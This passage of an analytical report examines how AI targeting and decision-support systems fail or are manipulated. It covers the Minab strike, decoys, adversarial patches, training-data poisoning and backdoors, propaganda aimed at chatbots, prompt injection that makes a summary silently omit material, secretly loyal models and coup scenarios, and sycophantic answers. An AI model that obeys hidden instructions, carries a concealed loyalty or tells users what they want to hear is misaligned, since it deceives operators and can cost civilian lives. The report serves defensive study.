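The officials did not know whether a review would have raised doubts about the site. A full team might also have been overloaded, since ten people reviewing 1,000 targets would have had 100 each. But its members would have looked for civilians first, while a planner mainly looks for the enemy. With current images or local maps, someone looking for schools near a naval base is more likely to find one than someone confirming that the base is still there.

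### Whether anyone trusted Maven too much

The officials told Bloomberg that some Centcom staff relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. If so, the staff assumed the software was making a check that, according to its maker, it was not meant to make. The officials did not make clear how many people believed this, what posts they held or why they believed it.

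Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the quality of the data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its software caused the error. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but said that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from the contract terms. Palantir's account of its software could therefore be correct even if Centcom's staff misunderstood what the software did. The company has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, so the check that staff expected was feasible, at least in some form.

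Misplaced trust in Maven contributed to the strike only if it led someone to skip a check of the school's record that could have found the error. The officials' claim of overreliance implies that this happened, but the published accounts do not show it for any particular person. An analyst who expected Maven to flag old data might also have had no time to check the Minab record, and in that case the trust made no difference.

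CNN's account points to a different failure. An officer who approves a target after reading that the intelligence is years old has knowingly accepted a risk, or perhaps assumed that someone later in the process would deal with it. Both accounts could be true of different people, for example if senior commanders received the warnings while more junior staff waited for Maven to produce them. It would help to know whether an alert attached to a database record also appeared on Maven's screen. If it did not, staff who saw no alert could have assumed the record was current.

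The warnings may also have been too common to be useful. Much of the intelligence for the opening targets was more than ten years old, so an alert about age would have appeared on many records that were still correct, and a commander could not have used it to identify which building had become a school. Parasuraman and Riley found that people stop responding to a warning that is usually a false alarm. Still, the commanders could have postponed strikes on the flagged fixed sites, because an attack on a building that has stood in one place for years can usually wait another day.

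In the first weeks after the strike, officials and former officials mostly blamed people. Albergotti's sources pointed to the thousands of staff who gather intelligence and build target lists over many years. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and called it a common human one. These statements came before the investigator submitted his report in April, while the claim about reliance on Maven came later from officials involved in the investigation. Both explanations can be true, because people created the false classification and reliance on Maven would help explain why others did not catch it.

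Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a closer look at the imagery or an internet search could have revealed the school. The Vals AI test casts doubt on the first suggestion, since Claude Opus 5.5 usually marked the school even though the photographs showed the wall. An internet search is more promising, provided that the designers tell the program to look for evidence that a target is wrong.

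### What a sceptical reviewer could have found

Scepticism about Maven alone would not have been enough to catch the error, because a reviewer who checked the official database would have found the same false classification there. A colleague who had used the database would have agreed with the classification, and a lawyer who had the target folder might have too. Bloomberg's sources said that confidence in the military classification stayed high at every stage.

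A reviewer asking whether the building was still military might have noticed the walls, entrances and play markings even in old images. According to The New York Times, targeting officials were using imagery that nobody had updated for seven years. If so, the images dated from about 2019, after those features had appeared. Albergotti may therefore be too generous in writing that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old images with current ones. However, the quality of the old images is unknown, and a planner who only needed coordinates would have had no reason to look for a playground.

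Evidence was also available outside the military's systems. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, and other public information showed a school at the site. A suspicious reviewer with internet access could probably have found enough in a few minutes to pause the strike for a closer look. But the reviewer would have needed a reason to check this building out of more than 1,000, or a rule requiring the same search for all of them.

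The United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran also concluded that US forces had not taken every feasible step to confirm that they were aiming at a military site, and that this lapse "went beyond negligence". According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in a second strike at Lamerd. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court needs to convict, and the report is not binding. The Pentagon declined to comment on it. The finding concerns the US failure to verify the target and does not depend on whether anyone trusted Maven.

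### How the false record travelled

None of these accounts alleges manipulation. The building was once part of a military base, and the official record was not updated after its use changed. The classification error therefore came from an outdated record, as in the imagined case of the depot that had become a clinic.

The false classification reached the strike list through the normal process. The DIA's coding went to Centcom, staff loaded it into Maven, and the site appeared among the recommended targets. At each stage, staff would have added details such as coordinates, a priority or a suitable weapon. These details made the target folder more complete but added no evidence about who used the building, and a later reader could easily have mistaken the fuller folder for confirmation that the classification was correct.

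The analyst's correction stayed in a separate tool, and somebody would have had to enter it into MIDB by hand. Linking the two systems would have removed that obstacle, but someone with the time and authority would still have had to act on an alert about the correction. If CNN's sources are right, senior commanders received the warnings about old data and approved the strikes anyway.

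## False outputs planted by an adversary

A false record planted by an enemy could have reached the Minab strike list through the same steps as the outdated one. A planted record is more dangerous because the enemy chooses which output to make false.

### Chosen and random errors

Suppose a system processes 1,000 inputs and gets 1 per cent of them wrong. Its 10 errors fall wherever the software happens to be weak, such as on a water tanker in shadow or a barn with a metal roof. An enemy then gains control of 10 inputs and makes 6 of their outputs false. The remaining inputs still produce about 10 errors, so the total rises to about 16, and measured accuracy falls only from 99 per cent to about 98.4 per cent.

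Staff would have trouble noticing this even if they could find every error. By chance alone, a system with a 1 per cent error rate makes 16 or more errors in about one in every 20 batches of 1,000.

The effect on decisions can be much larger. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 outputs inform strike decisions, and that the enemy's ten inputs produce ten of those 20. Random errors would make one of the 20 false about once every five batches. The enemy makes six of them false in a single batch, so about 30 per cent of the outputs behind strike decisions are wrong, and officers trust those six as much as the rest.

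Random errors also partly cancel out. If a classifier miscounts the launchers in ten valleys, some counts will be too high and others too low, and the total for the front may be roughly right. An enemy who wants to look weak will push every count down, and can keep using any successful trick until somebody notices it.

The adversary's main difficulty is that he seldom sees the outputs. He may have to judge his success by what the other side does, for example by whether a missile hits his dummy launcher. How much else he needs to know depends on where he tries to enter the system.

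### Decoys, camouflage and altered appearance

An enemy can deceive a camera without touching anyone's computers, because he controls his own vehicles and the ground around them. If he sets out a decoy, the operator sees a labelled box around something that looks right, perhaps with a high confidence score. She has nothing to question when he camouflages a real vehicle, because no box appears. A different kind of sensor may expose either trick. A wooden decoy launcher gives off no engine heat or radio signals, and radar may pick up a vehicle that netting hides from a camera.

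The Washington Post reported in August 2022 that Ukrainian forces had set out wooden replicas of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher. Ukrainian officials said that Russian drones spotted the replicas and that Russia fired at least ten cruise missiles at them within a few weeks. The officials had an interest in advertising their success, and it is unclear whether Russia used an AI classifier. If the officials' account is right, a convincing object in a drone's video was enough to prompt a strike.

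Russia may have tried to mislead image classifiers specifically. Satellite images from 2023 showed Russian bombers with car tyres laid across their wings. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising an aircraft with tyres on its wings. Others thought the tyres were meant to protect the bombers from drones, so Russia's purpose remains uncertain. A human analyst would still recognise the aircraft, but only if she looked at images in which the software had not marked one.

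### Printed patterns that confuse a detector

An adversarial patch is a more technical kind of camouflage, a printed pattern that an attacker calculates to make a particular detector fail. Tests against overhead cameras have had very different results.

Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, attacked four versions of a common object detector with patterns calculated to make it fail. The patterns worked when the researchers inserted them into digital images. One detector, trained on aerial pictures of cars, fell from 0.45 to almost 0 on a standard accuracy score that runs from 0 to 1. A random pattern of the same size lowered its score only to 0.27, so most of the drop came from the calculated design.

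The researchers then printed patterns on sheets of paper about 1.2 metres square. They fixed some to a Jeep in the California desert, laid others along its route, and filmed the Jeep from a drone, mostly at a height of about 120 metres. In 22 video sequences, they found no frame in which a pattern worked as intended.

They suspect that scale was the main reason. In a digital test, changing the pattern's relative size by about a tenth was enough to remove its effect. The mismatch is much greater in satellite images. Where each pixel covers 30 centimetres, a sheet 1.2 metres wide is only four pixels across. It would have to measure 48 metres on each side to fill the 160 by 160 pixels of the smaller digital pattern.

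Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, had more success at closer range. They put printed patterns on car roofs and filmed the cars from heights of about 40 and 60 metres. At 40 metres, the patterns cut the detector's average confidence that any object was present to between 20 and 34 per cent of its normal level. At 60 metres, the range was 21 to 75 per cent, so some patterns had lost most of their effect.

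Simply covering the roof caused part of the fall in confidence. In a digital version of the test, a random pattern on the roof lowered confidence by 29 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for a calculated one. Patterns placed around the car worked best in the digital test but worse than roof patterns outdoors, so an attacker cannot rely on digital tests to choose a method. Woo and Lee also knew everything about the detector, including its internal settings, which an enemy rarely would.

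An earlier study, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), called such attacks a realistic threat but found that their effect varied with lighting, weather, season and distance. Together, the tests support some concern about low-flying drones that use a detector the enemy has obtained, but they give little reason to expect a paper sheet to hide a truck from a satellite. An analyst who opened the picture would also see a vehicle with an odd pattern on its roof.

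### Poisoned training data

In data poisoning, an attacker puts false material in the data that a system learns from or consults. An attacker who wanted to poison a military image classifier's training data would need access to labelled images held by the armed forces and their contractors. But language models learn largely from public web pages, which anyone can write.

The attacker may want to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a chosen trigger appears, such as a particular phrase. Suppliers and insiders could also install one, but an outsider has to do it through the training data. An operator would see normal answers until the trigger appeared, and then perhaps a plausible false one. Ordinary accuracy tests would miss the backdoor unless they happened to include the trigger. An audit of the training data or a comparison with a model trained on different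 data might find it.

The best evidence on how much false material an adversary must plant in a model's training text comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each model's training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught it to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

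The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 documents but failed with 100. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data. If the percentage were 0.1, an attacker would need 260 million tokens (words or pieces of words) to poison the largest model. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of that model's training data.

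The team found the same pattern in later stages of training. By training an existing model further on examples of refused and answered requests, they could make it answer harmful requests whenever a trigger appeared. The attack's success depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

These experiments fall far short of showing that an adversary could plant a false intelligence report. Gibberish is easy to notice, and the researchers did not try to make a model call a clinic a depot whenever a certain town came up. More complex behaviour may take more documents. The researchers also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive the safety training that developers add before release. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's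 language from English to German. The researchers also put the documents into the training data themselves, whereas an adversary would have to get them past the developer's filters.

### Polluted open sources and databases

False public material can reach a language model's answers if developers include it in the training data or if the model finds it in a web search while answering a question. An enemy needs only websites or social media accounts to use either route.

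In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, the American Sunlight Project accuses the Pravda network, a collection of pro-Russian websites, of "LLM grooming", which means spreading propaganda so that models will absorb it. The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), whose developers filtered Russian state propaganda out of their training data.

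DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found some of this material in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use to train AI models. The archive held 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later.

Researchers at DFRLab, part of the Atlantic Council think tank, also tested whether archived propaganda ends up in a model. They gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentence of an article by RT, a Russian state outlet, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model completed the article almost word for word. The same test found no trace of another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Many pages from a Chinese network were archived without their content, because the archive's program could not read the way they were built.

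Llama's training data ended in December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles appeared, so the test does not measure that network's influence. A model that can complete a known article may not repeat its claims when asked a question. DFRLab cites the poisoning study as evidence that 250 documents can compromise even very large models, but the largest model in that study was about one-thirtieth the size of this Llama.

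There is better evidence that ordinary state media influence what models say. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, found that questions in Chinese drew more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders than the same questions in English. They also compared countries and found that models were more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom. That comparison is correlational, but they also found text from China's state-coordinated media in training datasets.

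The problem may be worse in languages with little other text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media make up as much as 17.8 per cent of web data in Uyghur. An analyst working on a region where such a language is spoken could get a government's version of events even if nobody set out to deceive her.

Researchers disagree about how often chatbots repeat false claims. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from Kremlin-linked sites, and the chatbots repeated the stories 33 per cent of the time, according to heise online's *Poisoning training data*. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* reports a later audit, run from two countries in April 2025, that asked four chatbots the same 13 questions repeatedly. Only 5 per cent of the 416 answers supported a false claim, and 8 per cent cited the Pravda network, often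 while warning that the claims were unverified.

The audit criticises NewsGuard for using obscure questions and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. In the audit's own tests, citations of Pravda sites came almost entirely from narrow questions that closely matched stories on those sites. The audit therefore attributes the citations to "data voids", subjects that reliable sources have barely covered, and concludes that most users are unlikely to meet this material.

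That conclusion is much less reassuring for intelligence analysts, whose job includes asking narrow questions about poorly covered subjects, such as who has been using the long building at the edge of a small town since spring. If the only posts about the building come from fake residents invented by the enemy, a search will find those posts whether or not the enemy meant to target language models. The audit also notes that someone can create a data void artificially.

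*AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) describes a more recent test, in which the British think tank Demos asked five models in three languages about 50 claims from the articles of a fake human rights group. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of Russia's Wagner mercenaries, founded the group in 2021. In 16.6 per cent of responses, the model endorsed the claims, repeated them uncritically or treated them as a legitimate side of the debate. Another 30.9 per cent discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions, and 52 per cent rejected or debunked the claims in some way.

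Some of these models were small or old. OpenAI replied that it had retired the model Demos tested, which had never been part of the public ChatGPT. The test is still relevant to a headquarters because military programs may also use models that lack a consumer chatbot's search settings and safeguards.

An operator who consults such a model might see a clear answer with a link to what looks like a human rights organisation. She could detect the problem by opening the link, finding out who runs the site, and checking whether the accounts of several apparent witnesses all come from one post. A model on a classified network may not search the live web, but analysts can introduce the same material when they upload open-source reports.

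False entries in a military database are much harder to plant, because the enemy needs a stolen account, a break-in or help from an insider. Once planted, a false entry looks as official to the operator as the records around it. The enemy could also delete a clinic from the no-strike list, leaving the operator nothing to notice. A log of who changed each record, and when, could expose either change if someone asked the account's owner whether they remembered making it.

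### Instructions hidden in documents

Prompt injection is text hidden in a document or message that a language model follows as an instruction. It works because the model receives the user's request and the document as one run of text and does not reliably separate instructions from material it should only read. An enemy does not need access to the headquarters' computers if staff load the document themselves, whether from a captured laptop, a forwarded message or a web page.

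Suppose an analyst asks a model to summarise 300 captured files, and one file contains an instruction to leave out every mention of a northern bridge. If the model follows it, the analyst gets a fluent summary of the rest of the material. She could discover the omission by reading the files or searching them for "bridge", but she asked for a summary to avoid reading them, and nothing in the summary gives her a reason to search for bridges.

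Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, tested a civilian version of this. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing email contained instructions to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack succeeded, the user saw a summary that looked normal and could miss the deadline.

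The scenario was part of a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. An attempt counted as a success only if the model carried out the harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, also gave no sign of it in its final answer. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, about 3 per cent of attempts. Attempts succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5 per cent) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5 per cent).

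An enemy would probably succeed less often per attempt than the contestants, who could see the assistant's conversation, knew exactly which action they had to trigger, and could try again after each failure. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the success rates as an upper limit for this kind of single-exchange attack.

A low success rate per attempt gives little protection, however, if an enemy can easily make many attempts. If an enemy planted 200 documents, each with an independent 0.5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be about 63 per cent. The enemy could also practise on models that anyone can use. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against each of the other models between 44 and 81 per cent of the time.

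Newer models can be more resistant. When the researchers replayed 2,679 successful attacks, 45 per cent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 per cent on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. But Dziemian and colleagues cite 2025 work in which attackers adapted their methods and broke defences with a reported attack success rate of zero. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the organisers have continued to run the contest, most recently in August 2026.

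The assistant's log of actions could in principle reveal an attack, but Dziemian and colleagues consider such logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. In an intelligence summary, the harm may also be an omission, which the log would not show.

### Forged images and messages

A forger can supply a false picture instead of trying to fool a classifier from a distance. If he pastes a realistic launcher into a photograph of a schoolyard, the classifier may correctly label it a launcher, and a human reviewer who checks the label against the picture will agree. A high confidence score would not reveal the forgery.

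Posting a forged picture or message online requires almost no access. In March 2022, NPR reported, hackers put a fabricated video of President Volodymyr Zelensky on the website of a Ukrainian television channel. In it, he appeared to tell his soldiers to surrender. The video was crude, and Zelensky quickly denied it. That forgery was meant for people, but an enemy could also post images or messages for an analyst's software to collect, perhaps about a minor place where nobody is able to deny them.

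An enemy would normally have to get into an army's network to alter images from the army's own drones or satellites. Hartnett and colleagues point out that someone with that access could probably do more damage in other ways. They consider an attack more realistic when one organisation collects the images and another processes them, because an attacker might change the files in transit. Headquarters that buy commercial satellite images rely on such arrangements.

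The operator would see an ordinary image with a plausible time and place. A digital signature, which shows whether a file has changed since its owner signed it, could expose later tampering but would not help if the forger had signed the picture. To detect that forgery, an analyst would need a second image of the same place from an unconnected source, or a mistake such as shadows that do not match the stated hour.

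### False supply data

Enemies can manipulate logistics software too, and they might need to change very little to do it. CSIAC's *AI Hacking* lists logistics among the military uses of AI and warns that the flexibility that makes AI useful also exposes it to manipulation. The Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* also lists logistics and warns that adversarial data can distort decisions.

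Suppose two artillery batteries each fire 100 rounds a day. Battery A has 150 rounds left and Battery B has 450, so the planning software should send tomorrow's only convoy to A. An enemy who has broken into the reporting system swaps the two figures, and the software sends the convoy to B. A runs out of ammunition after a day and a half, and the enemy attacks its sector that afternoon.

The logistics officer sees a sensible delivery plan. A check on total stocks would find nothing wrong, because the total is still 600 rounds. A phone call to either battery would expose the swap, as would comparing the reported stocks with recent deliveries and firing records. Ordinary reporting mistakes would also sometimes send a convoy to the wrong place, but it would be a coincidence if the battery left short was the one the enemy was about to attack.

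Breaking into the reporting system may be difficult, but the enemy can distort a demand forecast without doing so by staging a small attack near Battery B. B fires more, the software correctly records the increase, and it predicts that B will need more ammunition tomorrow. Nobody has falsified any data, so a phone call to B would only confirm the figures. To expose the deception, the officer would need intelligence about where the enemy was moving its main force.

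### Where the sceptics are right

Sceptics mainly argue that the enemy often lacks the access needed to attack military AI, that many published attacks fail in practice, and that old-fashioned deception costs less. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) examined attacks designed to hide objects from the US military's AI and found many of them infeasible in operations, because attackers would need to know too much about the system and reach it in impractical ways.

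An enemy with network access may need only a break-in to plant false outputs. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) argues that ordinary cyber attacks on an AI system are often more practical than mathematical attacks on the model. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) calls strong cyber defence the first line of protection against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks.

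These points apply unevenly to the different ways in.

| Entry point | Is access hard? | Does it fail outside the laboratory? | Does older deception cost less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoys and camouflage | No | Not always; replicas reportedly drew missiles in Ukraine | This is the older deception |
| Printed patterns | Yes, if the attacker must know the detector | Often, especially from a greater distance | Usually |
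| Poisoned training data | Easier for web text, hard for military images | Largely untested | Probably |
| False posts and websites | No | Working chatbots sometimes repeat them | They are cheap already |
| False database entries | Yes | Depends on the break-in | Often, for example by moving real trucks |
| Hidden instructions | No, if staff collect the document | Works on real models in simulated tasks | No close equivalent |
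| Forged images and messages | Only for official feeds | Varies with quality and source | Sometimes |
| False supply data | Yes for stock reports, no for feints | Not measured | Yes, a feint may do |

The argument from cost should worry commanders more than it reassures them. If a wooden launcher is cheaper than a calculated pattern, an adversary is more likely to use the launcher, and a strike on it wastes the same missile. Cyber defence does not protect against wooden launchers, because the camera and the network are both working properly.

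The argument from failed attacks is strongest for printed patterns, because researchers have tried them outdoors. The lack of evidence about poisoned training data and hidden instructions is harder to interpret. None of the studies above tested a military system, a victim may never discover a successful deception, and the enemy who carried it out has good reason to keep it secret.

The argument that an adversary lacks access to the system is also weakest for hidden instructions, because intelligence staff seek out the enemy's documents and feed them to their own software. A human reader who found an instruction to ignore the northern bridge would probably pay more attention to the bridge, but the software may follow the instruction.

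## False outputs that come from suppliers, insiders or the model

The company that trains a model, the people who maintain the platform and the model itself can all slant an output from inside. Unlike an outside enemy, they don't need to get false material into a headquarters by manipulating what a camera records or planting a document.

### Rankings, wording and hidden triggers

A supplier can steer a decision without writing anything false. If analysts have time to study only the top 40 buildings in a ranking, a programmer who wants to spare one building can lower its score until it ranks 41st, and a reviewer who checks all 40 files will find nothing wrong.

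Commercial interest could slant weapon suggestions in a similar way. Suppose the platform's supplier also sells drones, and it changes the platform to rank a drone first in 35 cases out of 100 instead of 30. Each suggestion would still look reasonable. An army that compared its records from before and after the change would need roughly 1,400 cases from each period to have a good chance of noticing. If it had kept the old version and could run both on the same cases, it would see every changed ranking.

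A supplier that installs a backdoor may also know which tests the customer runs, and can then choose a trigger that those tests don't include, such as a specific grid reference.

### The argument about secret loyalties

A model has a secret loyalty when someone has deliberately made it advance the interests of a particular person or organisation without disclosing this. Kwon and colleagues, in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, give an enemy state and an AI company executive as examples of who might benefit. They sort such loyalties by how often the loyalty is active and how much the model decides for itself, according to Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*. A backdoor that changes one label when a chosen phrase appears is active only in that case and leaves the model little to decide. At the other extreme, a model would work out in every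 task what would help its hidden principal, and do it.

*AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 paper by the research organisation Forethought, used the idea to argue that a small group could seize a country. Its argument depends on four premises.

1. *Someone who controls training can make a model loyal to them.* Kwon and colleagues report that this is already possible in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In a large company, though, many employees see the training data and might notice. A commenter on *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* also doubts that "loyalty" fits language models, which lack a person's continuity from one conversation to the next. That objection has less force against the definition above, because a tendency stored in the model's parameters is present every time it runs.
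2. *The loyalty survives testing.* Some of the loyalties that researchers planted escaped black-box audits, in which testers see only what goes into a model and what comes out. Auditors who can also examine the training data might do better. A broad loyalty should be harder to hide than a narrow one, because it affects more answers.
3. *Armed forces give the model real power.* Forethought's example is fully autonomous military robots that pass security tests and later carry out a coup. A government could decline to buy such robots, or buy from several suppliers so that no single one controls them all.
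4. *With that power, a small group no longer needs many people to cooperate.* Coup leaders have usually depended on soldiers to obey them, and loyal machines would not refuse. But other units, or other AI systems, could still resist.

If each premise had a 50 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole argument would have about a 6 per cent chance of holding. A secret loyalty in decision-support software requires only that the first two premises hold and that the software has influence over people who already follow its rankings.

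Kwon and colleagues also cite a leading model in public use that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The model was biased, but the finding alone does not show that anyone intended the bias, and the definition requires intent.

### A command system that could not show who did what

An insider does not need to retrain a model if the platform lets him change records undetected. On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, a chief technology officer in the US Army, signed a memo about the prototype of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, had won a $100 million contract to build it with Palantir, Microsoft and smaller firms. According to BNN Bloomberg (2025), Anduril boasted that it had a prototype working in a battlefield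 test eight weeks after winning the contract.

Stone reported for Reuters that Chiulli wrote "we cannot verify that the software itself is secure" and advised the Army to treat the NGC2 prototype as "very high risk". According to Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype 'Very High Risk'*, any authorised user could reach all the data, the system did not log what users did, and several outside companies' applications had serious vulnerabilities. If someone changed a no-strike list on such a system, investigators could not tell who had done it. The reports do not mention anyone having tampered with the prototype.

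The Army said it had since reduced several of the risks, Pomerleau reported in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. Leo Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said developers had fixed most of the problems within days or weeks, though one application still needed work. Anduril called the memo out of date, and Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025) relays a complaint that the concerns should have been discussed rather than put in a memo. A discussion might have been faster, but outsiders know about the gaps only because Chiulli wrote the memo.

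Early prototypes often lack controls, and reviews are meant to find such gaps. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the Army chose Anduril, with Palantir, in June 2026 to provide NGC2's common data layer, the first major contract beyond the prototype. After further exercises that summer, Army leaders called the system "ready to scale", according to the service's own account (U.S. Army, *Army leaders*). The assurances about the fixes come from the Army and its suppliers, all of whom want the programme to succeed.

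### The Pentagon, Anthropic and control of Claude

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is about how far a supplier may decide what its model will do. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the background. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in mass surveillance. In early March 2026, Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk.

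In a four-page memo on the security risks, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and that the military would be running a black box with possible "hidden biases or backdoors".

Judge Rita Lin rejected this case on 27 August. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that a Claude model does not change once the military has installed it. The company cannot see the military's prompts, alter the model or switch it off. To change Claude's behaviour, it has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version. Lin found no articulable basis for suspecting sabotage and ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising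 it.

She observed that many defence software vendors could try to slip unwanted functions into an update undetected, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. The risk Michael described may therefore exist with every supplier of such models, though he gave no good evidence that it was greater with Claude's supplier.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a parallel case. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the two courts applied different laws. The law in Lin's case concerned sabotage by an "adversary", while the one before the appeals court covered manipulation by "any person". The majority held that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access afterwards. According to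 ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but considered its motives legally irrelevant. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues more broadly that a vendor that can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk whether or not it intends sabotage.

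Neither ruling established that Anthropic had hidden anything in Claude. The two restrictions were open contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. The appeals court was concerned with the limits Anthropic trains into the model. If Claude refuses a task because of those limits, the operator sees the refusal and can use another tool. The operator would be misled only if Claude did the task badly and gave no indication of it.

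Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Meanwhile, Lin's injunction blocks one designation, and the other remains in effect.

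The Pentagon has been replacing Claude. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described a fast-tracked migration. On 20 November, Michael said that the military was not using Claude for "war activities" and that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. He had earlier talked about backdoors, but the reason he gave this time was that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development (Freedom Bunker, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

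Switching suppliers does not give the military control over training. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Pentagon contracts also have limits: its technology may not direct autonomous weapons, conduct mass domestic surveillance or make high-stakes automated decisions. Each company makes thousands of smaller training choices that no contract mentions, such as how readily a model expresses doubt.

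### Invented facts and agreeable answers

Most false statements by language models involve no intent. A model produces words that its training makes likely, and these can include a unit number or date that is in none of its sources. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) partly blames tests that reward a lucky guess and give no credit for admitting ignorance. OpenAI compared two of its models on a test of factual questions. o4-mini answered 24 per cent correctly and 75 per cent wrongly, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 per cent correctly but only 26 per cent wrongly, because it declined to answer about half the questions. A buyer who looked only at correct answers would have chosen o4-mini, which made almost three times as many errors.

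Language models also tend towards sycophancy, which means they shift their answers towards what the user seems to want. Developers train them partly on people's ratings, and people often rate agreement highly.

Imagine that a colonel suspects that a long building at the edge of town is a rocket store. She types, "What shows that this building is a rocket store?" The model replies that trucks come at night, that a wall surrounds the yard and that someone made a coded call nearby. All of this is in the files, but the trucks and the wall would fit a clinic equally well, and the call may be unrelated to the building. She asks, "So you agree with my assessment?" and the model answers that the evidence strongly supports it. Her deputy then tells the planners that the colonel and the system reached the same conclusion. But the colonel had supplied that conclusion in her first question, and the system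 had searched for evidence to support it.

A model's "yes" is weaker evidence the more often the model agrees with users who are wrong. Suppose there was a 30 per cent chance that the building was a rocket store before the colonel asked the model. If the model agrees with 90 per cent of correct suspicions and 10 per cent of mistaken ones, its agreement should raise the chance to 79 per cent. If it instead agrees with 60 per cent of mistaken suspicions because users phrase them as leading questions, the chance rises only to 39 per cent, even though the colonel reads the same answer.

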